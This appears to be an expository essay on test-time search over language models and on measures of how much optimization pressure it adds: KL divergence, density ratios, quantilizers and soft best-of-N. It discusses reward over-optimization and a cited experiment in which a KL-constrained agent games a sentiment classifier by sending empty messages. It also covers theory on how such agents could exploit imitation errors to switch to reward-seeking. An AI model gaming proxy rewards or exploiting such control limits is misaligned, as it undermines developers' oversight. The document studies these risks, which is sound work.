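# How much extra optimization pressure test-time search adds to a learned policy

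## Search on top of a learned policy

Test-time search means running a trained model many times on the same problem and using a score to decide which outputs to keep. A programmer might ask a language model for one solution and use it, or ask for fifty, run each against a set of tests and keep the one that passes the most. The network's weights are the same either way, but the chance of getting any particular program changes. Chess and Go programs have worked this way for years. For language models, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) describe parallel sampling followed by a majority vote or a verifier's pick as standard practice in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*.

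Search can substitute for a bigger model. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times in parallel on programming problems and used public or model-written tests to select among the attempts. This essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter model on the benchmark MBPP+ and beat it on three others, with about a quarter of the memory. Malach notes that the small model must be able to reach a correct solution within a modest number of tries.

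The base policy is the trained model that search starts from. Running a search procedure on it produces a second distribution over outputs, called the search policy. A developer who has studied only the base policy does not yet know what users of the search policy will get. The search procedure, the score and the base policy all affect how much the two distributions differ and whether the outputs that search favors are better or only score higher.

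### Policies, values and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. In chess, the situation is the position and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability π(y | x) of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities. An action can therefore be either a single token or an entire response, and search procedures exist for both.

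A reward is a number that grades what happened. The value function of a policy π gives, for each situation s, the average total reward that follows if π acts from s to the end:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | start in s, act with π ]

A value depends on the policy as well as the situation. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the same chess position against the same opponent might have a value of 0.9 for a grandmaster's policy and 0.3 for a beginner's.

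In chess, the rules supply the reward. A request to summarize a contract has no such rules, so developers usually collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Its output is a proxy reward, a score that a computer can calculate for any response. The true reward is what the designers want, and nobody can calculate that at scale. The two often agree, but they can differ because the reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons and picks up the judges' habits, such as favoring long answers. A test suite is also a proxy, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In experiments, researchers often substitute a "gold" reward model for the true reward so that they can measure the proxy against it.

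### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far the search policy has moved is its KL divergence from the base policy. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, then average these logarithms over the outputs of the search policy:

KL(π_search ‖ π_base) = Σ_y π_search(y) · ln[ π_search(y) / π_base(y) ]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The ratio inside the brackets, called the density ratio, is how many times more likely the output y is with search than without it.

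Suppose the base policy answers a question "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, and search makes the two answers equally likely. The density ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for "yes" and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for "no". The KL divergence is 0.5 · ln 5 + 0.5 · ln 0.56 ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. If search always returned "yes", the divergence would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Swapping the two policies in the first case, so that the average is over the base policy's outputs, gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51.

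Because KL divergence is logarithmic in probability, a large change in behavior can look small. A search policy that always returns an output the base policy produces one time in a thousand has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the base policy. If the base policy gives an output zero probability, any search policy that returned it would have infinite KL divergence, and a procedure that only selects among the base policy's samples can never return it. Malach's condition concerns this limit. The general term is coverage, which means how much probability the base policy gives to the outputs that a better policy would choose.

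### Optimizing in training and optimizing at use

Training also pushes a model toward high scores, and writers on AI alignment have borrowed a pair of terms from variational inference, a branch of statistics, to keep the two kinds of pushing apart. Direct optimization happens at the moment of acting. Given an input x, the system compares candidate outputs under an explicit score R and takes the best:

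y*(x) = argmax_y R(x, y)

Amortized optimization happens beforehand. Training adjusts the weights φ of a network f until its outputs match a data set D of inputs and good solutions,

φ* = argmin_φ E_D[ L(y*, f_φ(x)) ]

where L measures the mismatch. After that, a new input takes only one evaluation of the network. The name comes from bookkeeping: the training bill is large, but it spreads over every later use. A chess program that has only the rules and a great deal of computing time, and works through the tree of possible moves, is a direct optimizer. A network that has learned from millions of games to map a position straight to a good move is an amortized one.

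Reward models allow a closer comparison, because the same score can serve both approaches. A developer can use the reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusting the weights until the model's ordinary responses score highly. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged, generate many responses to each prompt and filter them with the reward model, which is called rejection sampling. RLHF requires a training run and then one generation per prompt. Rejection sampling requires no training beyond the reward model's own, but it needs many generations per prompt. The comparison is exact only if RLHF omits its usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even then, RLHF learns from scores, whereas amortized optimization is defined as learning from a data set of solutions. Fine-tuning the model on the responses that passed rejection sampling would fit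 that definition better.

The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of system seem to fail differently. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the score it optimizes. An amortized system is limited by its training data and its ability to generalize, so its behavior should stay near what developers have already seen. They can shape that behavior through the data as well as the reward.

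That second half is weaker. It assumes that extra compute goes into fitting a fixed data set more closely, but in reinforcement learning much of it goes into gathering more experience. With enough experience, the data will include the same unwelcome solutions that a search would have found. Also, no one has shown that a trained network cannot carry out something like a search internally. A powerful internal search looks difficult because a single pass through a network has a fixed length and no obvious room for branching, but the space of functions that such networks can represent is very large and poorly understood.

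It is more useful to treat direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum, with many strong systems in between. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a learned policy proposes moves, a learned value function lets the program evaluate positions without playing every line to the end, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. A language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers is harder to place. Each token comes from one pass through an amortized network, but later tokens can correct earlier ones, and using more tokens improves the answers. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models now keep improving at test time with far more compute than they used per task in training, which is in tension with the idea that amortized systems stay close to what they learned. Search with an explicit score on top of a separate base policy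 is easier to analyze, because there are two distributions to compare and the procedure maximizes a known quantity.

### What each procedure takes from the base policy

Best-of-N draws N complete responses from the base policy, scores each one once, usually with a reward model or a set of tests, and returns the highest-scoring one. Red Hat's *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling*, a software vendor's manual, lists it alongside self-consistency, a related method that uses agreement among the samples as its score and returns the most common answer. Best-of-N is the easiest procedure to analyze because its samples are independent, and the upper bound on its KL divergence from the base policy grows only logarithmically with N.

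Step-level beam search scores unfinished solutions, so it can drop one that goes wrong in its second line without completing it. For example, if the search keeps four partial solutions at a time, the base policy writes four possible next steps for each, and a process reward model (PRM), which scores partial solutions step by step, grades the sixteen results. The best four go on to the next round. Selection therefore happens at every step rather than only among complete responses, and it relies on a learned estimate of which beginnings are promising.

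Rollout replaces that guess with simulation. It tries each available action in a simulator, has the base policy play on to the end, and records the reward, repeating and averaging where chance is involved. It then chooses the action with the highest average. This score estimates the base policy's value after each action, so here the base policy simulates what follows and doesn't have to propose the candidate actions.

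Monte Carlo tree search looks further ahead and explores some moves more than others. It grows a tree of possible continuations over hundreds or thousands of simulations. Versions that start from a learned policy use its probabilities as a prior, so they visit likely moves first. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, a value network or a rollout estimates the position's value, and the search includes this estimate in the running average of every move on the path back to the root. During the search, each move's score is its running average plus a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks with more visits. When it finishes, the search usually chooses the move with the most visits.

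### A search in commercial use

Google has offered a search of this general kind, AlphaEvolve, to all its cloud customers since July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how it improves computer programs. The customer supplies a seed program, marked to show which parts can change, and an evaluator, a script that compiles, tests and scores each candidate. Google's Gemini models write variants of the program, the evaluator returns one or more scores, and the cycle repeats. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines. In three weeks the system went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs, and Klarna doubled the pipeline's throughput.

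Here, Gemini is the base policy and the evaluator's output is the proxy reward. Unlike in best-of-6,000, later candidates build on earlier ones, so they are not independent samples from the base policy, and the logarithmic ceiling does not apply to the run as a whole. The same is true of agents that communicate. Park and colleagues let groups of agents share a directory while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, and found that a team of k agents had the success rate of about 4k agents working alone.

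The evaluator's score can also diverge from the true reward. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator doesn't measure, for instance by producing fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. This is a general warning, not a report of an incident, but customers' accounts suggest how much thought goes into the score. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius reproduce a statement from the retailer Coolblue, which needed demand forecasts that were accurate over both the next 7 days and the next 28. Its metric combined the two horizons and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low. Without that penalty, a program whose forecasts led to empty shelves could have scored as well as one whose forecasts led to slight overstocking.

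Some parallel computation at test time doesn't use such a score. In the multi-agent mode that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6, a primary agent assigns tasks to subagents and then synthesizes their outputs. It can draw on every output without ranking them, in which case there is no proxy reward to optimize.

### Movement, proxy gain and true gain

When there is a score, three quantities need to be considered separately: how far the search policy moves from the base policy, how much the average proxy reward rises, and how much the average true reward rises. An invented example shows why one can't be inferred from another.

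Suppose a model answers a factual question in one of three ways. Half the time, it gives a short correct answer, which has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. In 40% of cases, it gives an obviously wrong answer, and both rewards are 0. In the remaining 10%, it gives a long, confident and wrong answer, which gets a proxy reward of 2 from the reward model but has a true reward of 0.

Best-of-N returns the confident wrong answer whenever at least one of the N samples contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N. It returns the obviously wrong answer only if all N samples are obviously wrong, which happens with probability 0.4^N. Otherwise it returns the correct answer.

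| N | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

Going from one sample to two raises the KL divergence, the proxy reward, and the true reward, mostly because the obviously wrong answers drop out. Between two samples and four, the KL divergence more than triples and the proxy reward rises again, while the true reward falls slightly. At sixteen samples, the proxy reward is close to its maximum of 2, but the true reward is far below what the model achieved without search, a case of over-optimization.

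The KL divergence does not settle the matter either, because it measures how far a policy has moved from the base policy but not in which direction. A policy that always gave the short correct answer would be ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats from the base policy and have a true reward of 1. Best-of-6 is 0.73 nats away and has a true reward of 0.53. If a model used two equally good wordings of an answer half the time each, and a search procedure always chose the first, the KL divergence would again be 0.69 nats, but both rewards would be unchanged.

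## Measuring how far search moves a policy

Researchers measure the distance between a search policy and its base policy in several ways, including KL divergence, bits of selection, the largest density ratio, the average density ratio, and how often the search policy beats the base policy. These measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, and only some of them limit how often a rare and harmful output can appear. All of them have short formulas for best-of-N.

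The formulas come from looking at ranks instead of responses. Let u be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, so that u = 0.9 means the response does at least as well as 90% of what the base policy writes. Suppose for now that the base policy has a huge number of possible responses, each very unlikely, and that no two have the same score. The rank of a single draw is then uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank of u or lower only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of this:

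f(u) = N · u^(N−1)

The base policy's ranks have density 1 everywhere, so f(u) is also the density ratio at rank u. With two samples this ratio is 2u, so the best responses become twice as likely, the median response keeps the same probability, and the worst responses almost never appear.

### Five measures of one search

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed measuring optimization in bits. An optimizer's power is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the share of all possible outcomes that it ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. If one in a thousand outcomes ranks that high, the optimization power is about 10 bits.

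The share of optimization due to search depends on which outcomes we count as possible and how likely we take each one to be. Any fluent paragraph scores hundreds of bits when measured against random strings of letters, but nearly all of those bits come from training. To isolate what search adds, we have to measure against the base policy. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, includes a default distribution that can serve as this reference.

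With the base policy as the reference, a response that ranks above a fraction u of the policy's responses is worth log₂(1/(1−u)) bits. The winner of best-of-N averages H_N / ln 2 bits, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. A single draw with no selection therefore already averages 1.44 bits, and each doubling of N adds close to one more. Commenters under Yudkowsky's essay objected that his definition leaves out the number of trials, and one suggested separating power, which shows in the outcome, from effort, which depends on how the search works. In best-of-N, power and effort rise together, because each extra bit takes about twice as many samples. A procedure that prunes bad beginnings early may get the same number of bits with much less effort.

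The KL divergence is the average of ln f(u) over the winners:

KL = ln N + (N−1) · E[ln u]

Since u^N is uniform between 0 and 1, −N · ln u has an average of 1, and so E[ln u] = −1/N. Substituting this gives

KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

The maximum density ratio is simply N, which f(u) reaches at u = 1.

Chi-squared divergence squares the search policy's probabilities before comparing them:

χ² = Σ_y π_search(y)² / π_base(y) − 1

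The chi-squared divergence equals the average density ratio between the search policy and the base policy, taken over the search policy's outputs, minus 1. For best-of-N it is (N−1)²/(2N−1), or roughly N/2 for large N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the same average without subtracting 1 as a coverage constant. A large constant means that the base policy covers the search policy's outputs poorly. For example, if a policy always returns one response to which the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the constant is 1,000.

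The win rate is the probability that a response from the search policy scores higher than a fresh response from the base policy, with ties counting as half. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N responses from the base policy. With the fresh response, there are N + 1 responses, each equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1).

| N | Bits of selection (average) | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum density ratio | Chi-squared divergence | Win rate |
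| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.33 | 66.7% |
| 16 | 4.88 | 1.84 | 16 | 7.26 | 94.1% |
| 128 | 7.84 | 3.86 | 128 | 63.3 | 99.2% |
| 8,192 | 13.83 | 8.01 | 8,192 | 4,095 | 99.99% |

When the number of samples rises from 128 to 8,192, the win rate hardly changes, the KL divergence roughly doubles and the maximum density ratio grows 64-fold. For any pair of policies, the KL divergence is at most ln(1 + χ²), which is at most the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. Capping the density ratio therefore also caps the KL and χ² divergences, but capping either of those does not cap the density ratio. Another limitation of the win rate is that it is based on the proxy reward, so responses that the reward model overrates count as wins.

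### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

For years, papers on best-of-N used ln N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. The derivation above assumes that every response is very unlikely, but language models often give one answer a substantial probability.

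The formula can overstate the KL divergence because it counts differences that don't affect the response. We can represent each response as a segment of the interval from 0 to 1, with width equal to its base probability, and arrange the segments from lowest to highest score. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a uniformly random point and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks N points and keeps the rightmost. The formula gives the exact KL divergence for the position of that point, but the user sees only the response. Within a wide segment, best-of-N favors points further to the right, and the formula includes this preference even though every point in the segment gives the same response. By the data processing inequality, discarding the exact position can't increase the KL divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound.

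The segments also give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a response y. It is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the total base probability of responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the total for those that score strictly lower.

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the failure with a model that has two equally likely answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only when all N samples are bad, which has probability 1/2^N. At N = 2, the true KL divergence is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. By N = 128, the true value has settled at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.86. Once search almost always returns the better answer, more samples barely change the output distribution. In the previous section's three-answer example, the KL divergence at N = 16 was also below the formula's value, at 1.53 nats rather than 1.84,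 and it can never exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

If no response has a base probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is at most 2N(N−1)δ. With δ at one in a billion and N = 128, that is about 0.00003 nats. The formula is accurate when N²δ is much smaller than 1, because the N samples are then unlikely to contain duplicates. When N times the base probability of the highest-scoring response is much greater than 1, the gap grows without limit. Between these regimes, the true curve can have plateaus. One of the paper's constructed cases has five possible responses. The best has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence levels off near ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats until N approaches 10,000, then climbs toward ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 as the best response starts to appear in the samples.

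A long essay or program will usually satisfy the condition for accuracy, but a short factual answer may not. On Gemma 9B, a Google model, the researchers found that the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for prompts like "What is the capital of France?" They suggest an estimate that uses ε, the base probability of the response that best-of-N actually returned:

(1−ε)^N · [ln N + (N−1) ln(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + (1 − (1−ε)^N) · ln[(1 − (1−ε)^N)/ε]

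This estimate is the KL divergence that would result if the returned response were the best one available and the probability below it were divided infinitely finely among worse responses. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Its average stayed at or above the true value in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but nobody has proved that it always does.

After the correction, the formula is still valid as an upper bound on how far the policy moved. However, published comparisons with other methods made best-of-N look worse than it was, because they overstated this movement. The win rate formula, N/(N+1), is also an upper bound, because ties reduce the win rate. In the two-answer model, best-of-N wins only 75% of the time even with unlimited samples, because the base policy also gives the good answer in half of the comparisons, and each of these ties counts as half a win.

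### What best-of-N can do to a rare output

Suppose the base policy produces some output with probability p. Best-of-N can return it only if it appears among the N samples, so its probability under search satisfies

π_search(y) ≤ 1 − (1−p)^N ≤ Np

The middle expression is the exact probability when the output has the highest score of all, and the last comes from adding up each sample's chance of being that output. The bound also holds for any set of outputs, such as all programs that contain a backdoor. It doesn't depend on the reward model, so even one that gives its highest score to backdoored programs can't raise their frequency by more than a factor of N.

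This limit is more reassuring when p, the policy's probability of producing the output in one sample, is small. If p is one in a billion, best-of-128 can raise the output's probability to at most 128 in a billion. If p is one in a thousand, best-of-128 can raise it to 12%, and best-of-8,192 can raise it to nearly 100%. Developers also have to know p, and directly estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes billions of samples.

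The same reasoning works for harms of different sizes. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the cost of an output. Its average under search is the average under the base policy of the density ratio times c(y), and since the density ratio is never more than N,

E_search[c] ≤ N · E_base[c]

If the base policy's responses cause an average of $1 of damage each, best-of-100 responses cause an average of at most $100 each. Setting c to 1 for one bad output and 0 for all others recovers the Np bound.

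Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around this sort of guarantee, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as taking a distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, and picking at random from the top fraction q by expected utility. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the original distribution, which is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. The harm can be anything that the utility function leaves out.

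Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility among all policies with density ratios no higher than 1/q. A developer can build a quantilizer by sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a single sample passes with probability w, the KL divergence is ln(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2.

| Procedure | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum density ratio | Win rate |
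| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 4 | 80% |
| Random choice from the top 53% | 0.64 | 1.9 | 74% |
| Random choice from the top 25% | 1.39 | 4 | 87.5% |

Best-of-4 wins more often than the threshold method at the same KL divergence, so Beirami and colleagues judge best-of-N superior, but the threshold method wins more often at the same maximum density ratio. The second comparison matters more to a developer who mainly fears rare disasters, while one who wants to preserve the base model's general abilities may prefer the first. The threshold method also needs four draws on average to reach the top 25%, the same number as best-of-4, although its count varies from prompt to prompt.

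MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that their performance depends heavily on the base distribution. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* examines how the case for quantilizing depends on hidden costs. If hidden effects can do harm but not much good, and the base distribution's average harm is tolerable, quantilizing gives the best available guarantee. If hidden losses are capped at a tolerable level, the agent might as well maximize. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer could discard rare actions with hidden benefits. Best-of-N has the same problem, since it can reduce the probability of a valuable but low-scoring response to nearly zero.

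*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a more basic complaint, that a quantilizer is more powerful than its generative model only to the extent that it is more dangerous, and that it takes a lot of compute to run. The first claim is right in the worst case, since a quantilizer can raise both the expected harm and the probability of a useful output by at most a factor of 1/q. But useful outputs and disasters need not be equally rare. If one sample in 50 contains a correct proof and one in a billion is a disaster, best-of-128 will usually return a correct proof, provided the score ranks correct proofs above other samples, and a disaster remains very unlikely.

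### A small KL divergence does not rule out rare events

Consider a policy that raises one output from a probability of one in a billion to one in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others alone. Its KL divergence from the base policy is

0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats

Best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any output, but its KL divergence of 0.19 nats is higher than that of a policy that makes one output ten million times more likely, raising its probability to 1%. The logarithm of ten million is about 16, and KL divergence weights it by the output's 1% probability, so the increase contributes only about 0.16 nats.

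Bits of selection and the win rate are no better here. Even if the rare output has the top score, it raises the policy's win rate only from 50% to 50.5% and its average bits of selection from 1.44 to 1.73. Best-of-2 raises them to 66.7% and 2.16. By contrast, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, compared with 0.33 for best-of-2, and the maximum density ratio is ten million, compared with 2.

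A KL divergence of D does imply some limit. If an event has probability p under the base policy, its probability a under the other policy must satisfy

a · ln(a/p) + (1−a) · ln[(1−a)/(1−p)] ≤ D

For an event with p at one in a billion, the limit is extremely loose compared with what best-of-N can do:

| N | KL bound (nats) | Highest probability that this KL divergence allows | Highest probability under best-of-N |
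| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.3% | 2 in a billion |
| 16 | 1.84 | 10% | 16 in a billion |
| 128 | 3.86 | 21% | 128 in a billion |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 42% | 8,192 in a billion |

Best-of-128 caps every density ratio relative to the base policy at 128. A policy trained to within 3.86 nats of the base policy has no such cap, so the two are not equivalent, even though their average movement may be the same.

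KL divergence can still be a reasonable measure when the stakes on any one output are limited. By Pinsker's inequality, which Aminian and colleagues use to bound how much true reward a policy can gain, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't change by more than √(KL/2). For the policy above, that limit is 0.27, and the actual change from one output moving to 1% is far smaller. An extra 1% of bad responses is a minor problem if the worst response is merely useless, but a serious one if a single bad output could do more harm than all the others combined. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative.

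Whether training would produce such a policy depends on the reward. The exact optimum of KL-regularized training is exponential tilting, which makes the probability of each response proportional to π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)), where r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength. If r ranges from 0 to R, no density ratio can exceed e^(βR), so a ten-million-fold increase requires βR to be at least 16. Clipping the reward and choosing a moderate β would prevent such an increase, but if the reward model's scores have no upper limit, a single extreme error could cause it.

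### When the base policy only imitates people you trust

The examples so far treat the base policy as safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a base policy is usually only a model of people whose behavior the developers trust. Training the model keeps KL(people ‖ model) small, and regularization keeps KL(agent ‖ model) small. Even together, these don't limit KL(agent ‖ people). Suppose the people never press a certain button and the model presses it one time in a thousand. If an agent copies the model exactly, KL(agent ‖ model) is zero but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite.

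Their main theorem concerns how easily an agent can exploit such errors. In the theorem, the model is an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every computable explanation of the people's behavior and initially gives more weight to shorter programs. Given any program that fits the behavior so far and an event that has never happened, a second program can copy the first until the event occurs and then pursue near-maximal reward. Both programs fit the behavior so far equally well. The second is longer only by the code needed to describe the reward, the event and the switch, plus a number that sets how much reward to aim for and depends on the history so far. If these additions take Δ bits, the learner must give the second program at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

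When the event happens, the learner therefore still assigns reward-seeking behavior a probability of roughly 2^−Δ, no matter how well the people behaved. An agent that switches to this behavior adds about Δ bits of KL divergence, and does so only once, because the learner then predicts that the behavior will continue. If Δ were 20, for example, a limit of 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime would allow the switch. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

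In another experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Unmodified Mixtral also served as the teacher's base policy, and the agent's architecture limited its total KL divergence from that policy to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its KL budget at the start to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, each of which earned a neutral 0.5. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's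 85% of the time.

A KL budget of 10 nats would ordinarily seem tight for a whole conversation. Since e^10 is about 22,000, an agent that always does one particular thing within this budget must be doing something the base model does at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimates how common this behavior is. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should look at the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

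The theorem is easier to criticize than the experiment. Its learner is uncomputable, and a real network doesn't consider every short program. The theorem also proves only that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, not that a particular training run would find it. In the experiment, the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. The failure they found is an annoying one, and it arises partly because the classifier gives half credit for silence. They acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test the theory directly, and that they did not confirm its claim that near-maximal reward tends to come from simple policies. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that optimization under a KL budget tends to amplify simple patterns to which the base model gives a small probability.

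This argument applies less to best-of-N, which can multiply a behavior's probability by at most N and so can't put its whole KL divergence into one improbable switch. If the base model gives a behavior a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million, best-of-128 raises it to no more than 1 in 8,000. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. But the point about imitation still applies, because the probability being multiplied is the base model's and not that of the trusted people. If the model gives a 1% probability to something they would never do, best-of-128 can do it up to 72% of the time.

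Other distance measures can be worse than KL divergence. One is total variation distance, which adds up absolute changes in probability. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, only the actions that are optimal for the reward become more likely, even when the base policy imitates people perfectly. The agent can then take an action that those people never take. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the base policy gives zero probability.

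Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading explanations of human behavior assigns to it. If the correct explanation is among them, the imitator never overestimates the probability that the people it imitates would take an action, so any agent within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of those people. The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for human help with the remaining probability. No one knows how to compute this for a large language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible.

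### Adjusting the pressure continuously

Best-of-N offers only whole-number settings, and at each of them it always takes the top score. Soft best-of-N adds a dial. It draws N responses as before, but then chooses among them at random, giving response i a probability of

e^(βr(y_i)) / Σ_j e^(βr(y_j))

At β = 0, the choice among candidates ignores their scores, so the outputs follow the base policy. As β grows, the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-N. Developers can therefore generate 128 candidates and still apply very little optimization pressure if β is small.

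If rewards lie between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most

ln[ N / (1 + (N−1)e^(−βR)) ]

A response gets its largest advantage when its own reward is R and its N−1 rivals all have a reward of 0. The expression inside the logarithm limits the density ratio, so the protection against rare outputs still holds and is stronger. That limit is at most N, and it is also at most e^(βR) no matter how many samples the developer draws. As β goes to infinity, the KL bound approaches ln N, which is looser than ln N − (N−1)/N by almost one nat when N is large.

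Raising N at a fixed β brings soft best-of-N closer to exponential tilting. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the tilted policy, averaged over the tilted policy's outputs, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. With 128 samples and R = 1, the bounds are as follows:

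| β | Cap on density ratio | Bound on KL from the base policy (nats) | Bound on KL from exponential tilting (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 2.86 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 69 | 4.23 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 127 | 4.85 | 43 |

Drawing 128 samples reproduces the tilted policy almost exactly for β up to about 3, with no training. At β = 10, the bound for 128 samples is useless, and lowering it to 0.01 nats would take about 550,000 samples. At this β, the tilted policy concentrates on responses that a small sample may not contain.

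Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also compare the procedures on a toy model with three outputs, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The base policy's average reward is 0.086. Best-of-2 moves 0.084 nats from the base policy and raises the average to 0.145, while exponential tilting with the same KL divergence raises it to 0.174. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so much of its movement goes toward replacing the worst output with the middle one, which is hardly better. Tilting also depends on the size of the differences, and it roughly triples the probability of the top output, while best-of-2 almost doubles it. Tilting therefore gains more reward per nat but has a higher density ratio on the output with the most extreme score, which is a disadvantage if that score is wrong.

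Best-of-N and exponential tilting sometimes coincide. The density N · u^(N−1) equals N · e^((N−1) ln u), so best-of-N is an exponential tilt with the logarithm of the rank in place of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that best-of-N matches tilting by the actual reward only if that reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of ln u. Exact agreement also requires a continuum of outputs. With a vocabulary of d equally likely words and the same form of reward, the KL divergence between the two methods falls roughly as 1/d². They also prove that the KL divergence per token goes to zero as texts get longer, if N grows exponentially with the length, each token depends on recent ones, and the reward adds up along the sequence. The total divergence over a long response may still not be small.

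In an experiment, Aminian and colleagues had Olmo 2, a 1-billion-parameter model, answer prompts from a safety data set. They selected responses with either a strong or a weak reward model, then used another language model's judgments in place of the true reward. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and a finite β reduced the damage. In their theory, ordinary best-of-N is preferable when the proxy reward is accurate, so the right setting depends on the reward model's errors as well as on how far the policy moves.

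## What rollout and policy iteration guarantee

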